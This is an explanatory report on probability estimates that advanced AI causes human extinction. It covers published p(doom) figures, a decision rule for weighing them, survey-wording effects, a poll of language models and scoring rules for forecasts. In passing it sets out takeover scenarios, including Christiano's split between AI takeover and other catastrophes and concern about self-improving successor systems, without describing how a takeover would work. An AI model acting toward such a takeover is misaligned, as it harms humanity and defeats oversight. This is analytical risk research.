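# Using extinction-risk probabilities to decide whether to build advanced AI

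## What the probabilities are and what the choice is

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence, and some who study it, think it could end humanity, and many of them put a probability on that. The probability usually concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, rather than the chatbots and coding agents of 2026. (Other writers say "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "transformative AI", which overlap in meaning but differ somewhat.) People informally call this probability p(doom), for "probability of doom". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in an online comment in 2009, and newspapers picked it up in 2023. People now also use these probabilities to argue that companies and governments should or should not build advanced AI, but a probability alone is not enough to decide that.

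The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post received over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of the risk. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had already signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

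Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that company leaders now want a slowdown too, so that regulation can catch up. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he expects China to gain from it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown and, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), names centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Other opponents of delay have argued in print that people will also die during the wait from diseases that advanced AI might cure.

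### Giving a number to something that has never happened

A weather service can check its forecasts against a record. Over many days when it gave a 30% chance of rain, it should have rained on about 30% of them. There is no such record for human extinction, so the probabilities people give are subjective. Each is a number for how strongly a person believes that extinction will happen.

One standard way to measure the probability a person assigns to extinction from AI is to compare it with a draw from an urn. The urn holds 100 balls, some of them red, and she is asked whether a blind draw is more likely to come out red than AI is to drive humanity to extinction by 2100. If she picks the draw when 20 balls are red and extinction when 5 are red, her probability lies between 5% and 20%. Repeating the question with other numbers of red balls narrows the range. The procedure does not require that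 the event has happened before.

Under probability theory, a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and she can't consider extinction more likely than a wider category of outcomes that includes it. But one person can put the probability of extinction at 1% and another at 90% without either breaking these rules. The people who give these estimates also don't share a method. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, that each estimate reflects its holder's own assessment of factors such as how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

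Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios. In 2024 he explained that his own impression was above 50% and that the lower figure came from giving weight to what other people think. He also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", a remark that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeats. Such a guess is too rough to justify a second decimal place, or perhaps even a first digit, but it still has some content. Someone who says 10% denies both that the danger is negligible and that extinction is the likely outcome.

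### What "doom" covers

In this report, extinction means the death of all, or nearly all, humans. Existential catastrophe also includes any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future, such as a world where people survive but AI systems, or a regime that nobody can remove, decide everything. Grey and Segerie distinguish both from "catastrophic" risks, which affect around a tenth of the world's population or more but leave room for recovery. People who give p(doom) figures may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization, or a loss of control that kills nobody.

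A person's p(doom) depends on which outcome counts as doom. Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly led that work at OpenAI, at 46%. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die in those ten years. Of those 20 points, 11 came from AI taking over and 9 from things like a more destructive war during a period of very fast change. So 46%, 20% and 11% could each be defended as Christiano's p(doom).

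His 9 points also show how hard it can be to say which deaths are "from AI". Risk from AI also differs from risk from all causes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate a chance of under 5% that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050, and an 8.5% chance of catastrophe from any cause by then. If both figures use the same threshold, at least 3.5 points come from something other than AI. Refusing to build advanced AI would therefore leave some risk, but not necessarily 3.5%, because the forecast is for the world on its current course, where AI might make pandemics and wars more likely or help to prevent them.

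### The published estimates

Personal estimates of the risk range across almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. In 2024, LeCun put it below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping humanity out. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is a reply to the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The reply gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everybody, and a separate figure for the chance that people use AI to do this.

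In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. TechSpot reports that he thinks the risk from current models is low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't specify the outcome. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence with current methods. According to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, he said in October 2026 that he saw a more than 50% chance that "we don't have a decade". The highest of these estimates is from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, listed as 99.99% by Axios and 99.9% by Grey and Segerie. The chance of survival is ten times greater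 in the second figure than in the first.

Few of these estimates can be compared directly. Hubinger and Soares give a period of ten years, while Amodei doesn't specify one. Some estimates are also conditional. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a probability of 50%, but only if somebody creates superintelligence. For this reason, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against direct comparison. It also marks which of the people giving estimates build or fund the systems they are assessing.

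Differences in wording don't explain the whole spread, though. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet gave 50 Nordic researchers and experts the same definition and date, asking how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

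### From a probability to a choice

Suppose somebody could decide, on everyone's behalf, whether the world builds advanced AI. Nobody actually has that power, and one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The simple case is still the place to start. Each option ends either in extinction or in survival over some fixed period, say a century. Give extinction the value zero, and multiply the value of each surviving world by the chance of reaching it. Building is better when

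(1 − risk if built) × value if built > (1 − risk if not built) × value if not built

Dividing through gives the condition in a handier form:

value if built ÷ value if not built > (1 − risk if not built) ÷ (1 − risk if built)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10% with advanced AI and 3% without it. For building AI to be worth the risk, the surviving world with AI must be at least 0.97 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.078, times as good as the surviving world without it. Extinction is the zero point on this scale, so the required gain is about 7.8% of everything that makes survival without AI worth having. That is a much larger improvement than a 7.8% rise in incomes.

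For other pairs of risks, the table gives the same ratio, which is how many times as good the surviving world with AI has to be for building it to break even.

| Risk if built | Risk if not built: 0% | Risk if not built: 3% | Risk if not built: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 100 | 97 | 90 |

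For someone who puts the risk of building at 1%, the answer depends on the risk of not building. If that risk is higher than 1%, the rule favors building even if it makes the surviving world slightly worse. If they put the risk of building at 99%, the risk of not building hardly matters, and the answer depends on whether a world with advanced AI could be some 90 or 100 times as good as one without it. In the middle rows, two people can agree completely on the risk of building and still disagree about what to do. At 50%, for example, someone who thinks survival with advanced AI would be worth three times as much as survival without it should, on this rule, build.

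The rule needs four quantities, but public debate usually includes only one, the probability of doom. Axios compares a 10% p(doom) to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is persuasive because everyone can fill in the other three quantities without thinking. A passenger who stays home runs almost no risk and loses only a trip, and no ordinary trip improves a life by the 11% needed to justify a 10% risk. People who favor building advanced AI dispute those three quantities in the case of AI. They think that humanity is in some danger without it too, or that its benefits would be worth far more than a trip.

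Harford makes a related complaint with a story about a mainframe computer company. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether mainframes or smaller machines would meet it. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped them much in deciding what to make.

The one available number also has to be adjusted before it can be used in the rule, partly because the two-outcome version leaves out the outcomes between extinction and a good future. With Christiano's figures and the same 3% for the world without AI, the world with AI has to be 21% better if only his 20% counts as the loss and every other future counts as full survival. It has to be 80% better if all the ruined futures in his 46% are as bad as extinction. A fuller rule would give those futures their own value, which could be anywhere between the values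 of extinction and full survival, or below zero for a future worse than extinction.

The rule also requires a conditional probability, the chance of extinction given that people build advanced AI. A figure like Hubinger's "within the next decade" also includes the chance that they don't build it in time. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 10%, sees a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in that time, and sees no extinction risk from lesser systems. Her risk if it does arrive is then 20%, and the surviving world with AI has to be 21% better instead of 7.8%.

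## How surveys ask for the probability, and how wording changes the answer

The people quoted so far each answered a question of their own choosing. Survey researchers put the same question to many people, so the answers can be compared. They have to choose the event, the period, the assumptions respondents should make, the form of the answer and the people to ask. Each choice can change the result, usually by some percentage points but in one experiment by a factor of several hundred thousand.

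Some surveys ask about events far short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Single hurricanes have caused losses that large, so these answers are weak evidence about extinction.

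Answers also depend on what the question tells people to assume. People should give a lower probability if the question leaves open whether advanced AI arrives than if it tells them to assume that it does, which is the version the decision rule needs. Researchers can also add assumptions about how people will build it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked an audience at Harvard to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which excludes futures in which governments step in to prevent a disaster. That question suits a government that wants to know what happens if it does nothing, but a forecast would have to include those futures.

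### One person's answers to several questions

Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the probability depends on which event is being estimated, because the same person made all of them. In "My views on 'doom'", the 2023 post that the previous section's figures come from, he also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by systems that those AIs build. He gave 11% to a takeover that kills most people, so by his numbers about half of takeovers would leave most people alive, at least for the ten years that his estimate of deaths covers.

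His 46% for an irreversibly ruined future consists of the 22% for an AI takeover, the 9% for wars and other disasters that kill most humans without a takeover, and another 15% for ruining the future in some other way during a period of very fast change. The best-known survey asks roughly for the probability that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. Without changing his beliefs, he could give three different answers, depending on how he interprets the question. He should answer 22% if he counts only takeovers, 31% if he adds the wars and other disasters, and 46% if he considers humanity powerless in every future it has ruined.

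Christiano also wrote that his numbers vary from day to day. He might give 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another, usually without having learned anything new. A survey that reaches each person only once can't separate this variation from real disagreement.

### What AI researchers answered

Polls on this subject date back to at least the early 1970s, when the AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. One question asked about the risk of an eventual takeover by machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

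Müller and Bostrom (2016), who recount this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, ran their own in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 18% to the worst outcome. The abstract gives a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out bad or extremely bad, which includes the 13% for "on balance bad".

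The overall mean of 18% depends heavily on who was surveyed. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, and the mean probability of existential catastrophe was 24% among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 100 most cited AI authors and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The first group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. If the four groups were weighted equally, the mean would be 14%.

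AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey. The researchers contacted everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 responded. Respondents gave the probability that a named cause would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

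| Version | Cause named in the question | Period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the versions asks about extinction alone, and none assumes that advanced AI arrives.

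In the general version, the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) is more than three times the median (the middle answer when they are sorted by size). Five hypothetical respondents who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce exactly these figures, a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. If the highest answer rose from 60% to 100%, the mean would rise to 24.2% and the median would stay at 5%. No low answer could offset one that high, because a probability can't go below zero.

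The real answers have the same lopsided shape. The middle 90% of them run from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The two averages alone are enough to show how worried the upper half is. The lower half gave at most 5% each and so contributes at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other 13.7 points must come from the upper half, whose average answer is therefore at least 27%. Both "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put it at 16%" are defensible summaries, and each leaves out this division. (Whether to use a median, a mean or some other way of pooling is a separate problem.)

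A small shift in answers can double the median, because people like round numbers and almost nobody answered between 5% and 10%. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% in the general version and 51% in the loss-of-control version, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

### Answers that don't fit together

The answers to the three versions are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI systems is one of several ways in which advances in AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of those ways together. But respondents gave it a higher mean probability both in 2023 (19.4% against 16.2%) and in AI Impacts' smaller 2022 survey (20.5% against 15.7%). Each person answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. However, random assignment should make the groups alike, and the 2023 gap is about 2.7 times its standard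 error, so it probably isn't due to chance. A more likely explanation is that people find an outcome more probable when told how it might come about.

Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and did not change the median. Either the researchers think nearly all of the danger falls within the next century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

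The gap is larger between these answers and those to another question in the same survey. All respondents also received an updated version of Müller and Bostrom's question, which assumed the arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%, and the median was 5%. One would expect higher answers than in the general version, because this question assumes that the technology arrives. Some respondents may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. The answer format may also have lowered the figures, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of them milder.

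This question is the closest of these to the one the decision rule needs, because it asks about a world in which somebody has built the technology. If the risk without AI is 3%, as in the previous section, the surviving world with AI must be 6.6% better to justify a 9% risk and 15.8% better to justify a 16.2% risk. Largely the same researchers gave both risk estimates within the same few minutes.

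Wording affected the forecast dates even more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. This difference matters for any extinction question with a deadline, because someone who expects the technology in 2116 has little reason to assign much risk to the years before 2100.

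Critics say that the extinction question itself produces alarming results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* blames the way AI Impacts framed its questions. The five-outcome question partly answers this objection, because it offers "extremely good" on the same terms as "extremely bad", and 58% of respondents still gave the worst outcome at least 5%. Katja Grace, who has led all of the group's surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she thinks misunderstandings have made people underrate the methodology. But she and her co-authors accept the critics' underlying point that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question isn't an accurate guide.

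AI Impacts fielded a fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026. In the general version, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The median doubled mostly because respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move it from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Either researchers had become slightly more worried, or those who answered in 2024 were a slightly more worried group. Their answers also don't take into account anything AI systems have done since the end of 2024.

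### Percentages and "1 in X"

All of these surveys ask for percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction risks, tested what happens when members of the public answer in odds instead. The college graduates in its experiment reportedly gave a median of 5% when asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when asked for a "1 in X" chance. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues cite the experiment as an extreme example of framing.

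The low answers came from people who had seen example odds for other improbable events, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the scale and how much from the examples. Both could matter. A person who considers extinction very unlikely will tend to write 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, because few people ever use a number like 0.0001%, which is one in a million. On an odds scale, the same person has to pick a large number, and may have no firm view on whether it should be a thousand or ten million. The example odds give them something to compare extinction with, but also suggest what sort of number the researchers expect.

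Most people probably have no belief precise enough to choose between 1 in 15 million and the answer they give as a percentage, so we shouldn't conclude that the public really believes in 1 in 15 million and that the percentage scale hides this. The experiment shows that a percentage question can separate people who think extinction is likely from people who don't, but can't separate a risk of 1% from one of 1 in a million. Some surveys make this worse by offering ranges. In calculating their average, Kestin and Soares counted every answer in their lowest range, "under 5%", as 2.5%, even if the audience member believed the risk was 1 in 15 million.

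This difference has a large effect on the decision. If the risk without AI is 3% and the risk from building it is 5%, the surviving world with AI has to be about 2% better than the one without it for building to be worthwhile. If the risk from building is 1 in 15 million, building is worthwhile even if it makes the surviving world nearly 3% worse. But the risk without AI is also someone's estimate, and a percentage scale could inflate it too. If a person writes 5% for both risks because that is how she expresses "unlikely", the surviving world with AI only has to be as good as the one without it, just as if she had written one in a million for both. The errors distort the decision most when the two numbers come from different surveys with different scales.

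It isn't clear how far any of this applies to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues expect the researchers' quantitative training to protect them to some extent. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave a higher median answer (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). We would expect the opposite if practice in thinking about improbable events lowered estimates, as the example odds seem to do. I don't find this argument entirely convincing, since people who are already worried are also more likely to spend time thinking about the subject. Asking AI researchers the odds version of the question would be a better test.

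### Who answers

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them answered. In both questions, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but he gave a different cause in each. The median answer was 20% when the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

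People often cite these results as the views of safety researchers, which is fair, and sometimes as the views of the best-informed experts, which is harder to defend. Few people would take a job reducing a risk they considered negligible, so the high median partly reflects who enters the field, and it would be high even if nobody had learned anything there. Also, fewer than four in ten of the people Bensinger wrote to replied, and those with strong views may have been the most willing. But selection can't explain the whole gap between his 30% and the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because he asked about a future drastically worse than it could have been, which is a much broader event than extinction or disempowerment.

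General AI researchers are a selected group too. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason not to build it, so the people who remain may be more optimistic than those who left or never joined. Many AI experts have also had limited exposure to core concepts of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). I know of no large group of experts that has studied the arguments and wasn't selected for either worry or optimism.

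Non-response adds further uncertainty. In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and 47% of those who saw the general version of the question gave 10% or more. The share among all the researchers contacted would be 7% if every non-respondent would have answered below 10%, and 92% if every one would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is realistic, but the response rate alone doesn't rule them out, so trusting the survey's result requires other evidence about who didn't respond.

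That evidence is fairly reassuring. AI Impacts described the subject only vaguely in its invitations and offered $50 for taking part, which should attract people with no particular interest in extinction. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. More than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but 59% of those who did gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. Answers differed more by where people had studied. In the general version of the question, the median was 10% among those who graduated in Asia and 5% among those who graduated in North America and Europe.

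The December 2024 survey had a lower response rate, 10%. AI Impacts finds its invitees through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey therefore underrepresents researchers at those companies. These researchers are the closest to the systems in question and have the most money at stake.

Some people refuse to take part because they reject the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences whose participants Müller and Bostrom surveyed, told them that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". If many skeptics react like this, surveys will overstate the risk. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. On average, these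 three didn't expect human-level machines any later than the original respondents did, but three answers are too few to show much, and the comparison didn't cover how dangerous they thought such machines would be.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the general version of the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. He queried each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

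The 241 answers are not independent judgments, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if they were. Their standard deviation of 4.6 points gives the mean a standard error of only 0.3 points, but that calculation assumes independence. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys, and developers then trained them further to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Among the explanations that came with the answers, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Models that reproduce a rough average of what people have written will all give answers near the middle of the human range.

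Errors that the models have in common make the number of models almost irrelevant. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, then *n* models are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a figure used only for illustration, the 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent models. The shared error would not be visible in the results, because the models would agree just as closely as they do now if the surveys they learned from were all too high by the same amount.

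Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. This is harder to explain as models repeating published figures. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Kauk considers whether the more capable models draw on some knowledge of what they can do, but notes that his results don't show this and that price is an imperfect measure of capability. Newer models' estimates were more uniform than older models' but no higher, and the uniformity might mean that newer models share more of their training data. He suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers withhold the published figures from training.

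## Scoring forecasts of an event nobody would survive to check

The people who answered these surveys lost nothing if they answered carelessly. Forecasting tournaments try to fix that, normally by waiting to see what happens and paying the people whose forecasts came closest. Nobody can do this for extinction, so researchers have looked for something else to reward.

### How a formula can reward honesty

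One obvious formula for turning a forecast into a payment rewards people for lying. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The organizer counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and takes off points equal to the distance between her forecast and the outcome. If she reports 20%, she can expect to lose 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 points. If she reports 0%, she can expect to lose only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20 points. She does best by reporting 0%, and so does anyone else who gives the event less than a 50% chance.

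Under a *proper* scoring rule, a forecaster can't expect a better score than the one she gets by reporting the probability she really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance:

Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

With the same 20% belief, she now expects to lose 0.16 points if she reports 20%, about 0.18 if she reports 5%, and 0.20 if she reports either 0% or 40%. The same holds for any belief. If she believes q and reports p, her expected penalty is

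q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on what she believes, so she can't reduce it by misreporting. The second is zero if she reports honestly and positive otherwise.

The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens loses one point under the Brier score and infinitely many under the logarithmic score.

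Real contests don't always reward honest forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) contains a proof that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a large public forecasting site, isn't proper. Prizes can also discourage honest forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. If only the top few forecasters win money, tenth place pays no more than last, so a bold forecast may offer a better chance of winning than an honest one.

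### Two problems with extinction

Discussing a contest on nuclear war, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) pointed out that few people care how much money they will have in eighty years, and that nobody can collect their winnings if civilization is gone. The second problem also removes the incentive to forecast honestly. A forecaster is scored only if humanity survives, in which case the outcome is 0 and her Brier penalty is p², where p is the probability of extinction she reported. She minimizes this penalty by reporting 0%, whatever she believes, even though the same scoring rule is proper for events such as rain or elections.

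Even an observer who could outlive humanity would learn little from a single outcome. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, the squared-error penalty is 0.0009 points for the first and about 0.00001 for the second. They had put the chance of survival at 97% and 99.62%, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should afterwards favor the second by only 50.7% to 49.3%. It would take 87 such survivals in a row to favor the lower forecast by ten to one.

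Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and events that could stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

### Paying people to predict each other

One alternative is to score forecasts against other forecasts. John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to forecasting. An organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that don't communicate. Everyone submits a forecast, and the organizer pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. The organizer pays immediately, whether or not the event ever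 happens.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers is supposed to draw out honest forecasts. If a forecaster thinks the others are skilled and are trying hard to find the right answer, her best guess at their answer is the one she reaches by trying hard herself.

Karger and colleagues use an example to illustrate the risk that no forecaster tries. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could each write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three pick the same one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But suppose Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know at least one person will, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Then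 500 million is the only answer all three can settle on.

The example makes one diligent person look more influential than she would be in practice. Anna matters because everyone loses the prize if there is a single mismatch. When organizers pay people for coming close to the median of a dozen forecasts, one diligent forecaster barely moves the median, so the method needs most of the group to be diligent, or at least to expect each other to be.

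The other assumption, that careful people will reach the same answer, is the one that AI risk strains most. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, and her best forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (a × her own estimate + b × the average she expects from others) ÷ (a + b)

Here a is how much the truth matters to her and b is how much the prize matters. In the model, her own estimate equals the one she expects from the others, because everyone's information is unbiased and she has no reason to expect the others to err in a particular direction. But suppose she thinks the risk of extinction is 30% and expects the others to say 1%. She should report 15.5% if truth and prize matter equally to her, and 3.9% if the prize matters nine times as much. In that case the method rewards conformity. It also can't detect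 a mistake that everybody shares.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. This is convincing for elections and economic output, which such forecasters have predicted accurately before, but they have no record of predicting extinction.

A forecaster might also hold back something only she knows. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large tournament she would rarely be the only one who knew it. Suppose she read it in an article, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding that article. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works for facts that people accept once they see them. It doesn't help much with an argument that AI is dangerous, because all 50 could read the argument and 45 could reject it.

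The evidence for scoring forecasts against other forecasts comes from questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They told one group that they would score its forecasts against what happened, and a second that they would score its forecasts against those of a superforecaster panel. A third group knew that accuracy wouldn't affect the prizes. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the first group did slightly better than the second. However, people predicting what a panel will say about COVID-19 cases can look up the current number, as can the panel, and there is no such number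 for extinction.

Their other study is less reassuring. In the summer of 2020, two teams, each with a dozen skilled forecasters, predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how various policies would change the total. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and about 317,000 died in the first nine months of 2021 alone. The teams may have been right about which policies were better, but they badly underestimated the death toll, and reciprocal scoring would still have given them good scores as long as both made similar errors.

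### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to a post that Williams wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A companion post by Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but its own table has AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.) The organizers had advertised for participants on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken extinction risk seriously. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, directed volunteers to a form with questions about their views on such risks.

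Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team. The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy, hoping that subject experts and skilled forecasters would learn from each other.

For questions about years after 2030, each participant gave her own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. According to Hadshar, only the predictions about others counted towards her reciprocal score. This important change from the original method gave participants much less reason to conform, because someone who believed 30% could write 30% and still earn a good score by predicting that others would say 1%. But the score didn't reward her for making the 30% honest or careful. The tournament relied on good faith, team discussion and the prizes for reasoning to encourage honesty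 and care.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. These are the median forecasts for 2100, from Hadshar's post and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
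| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |

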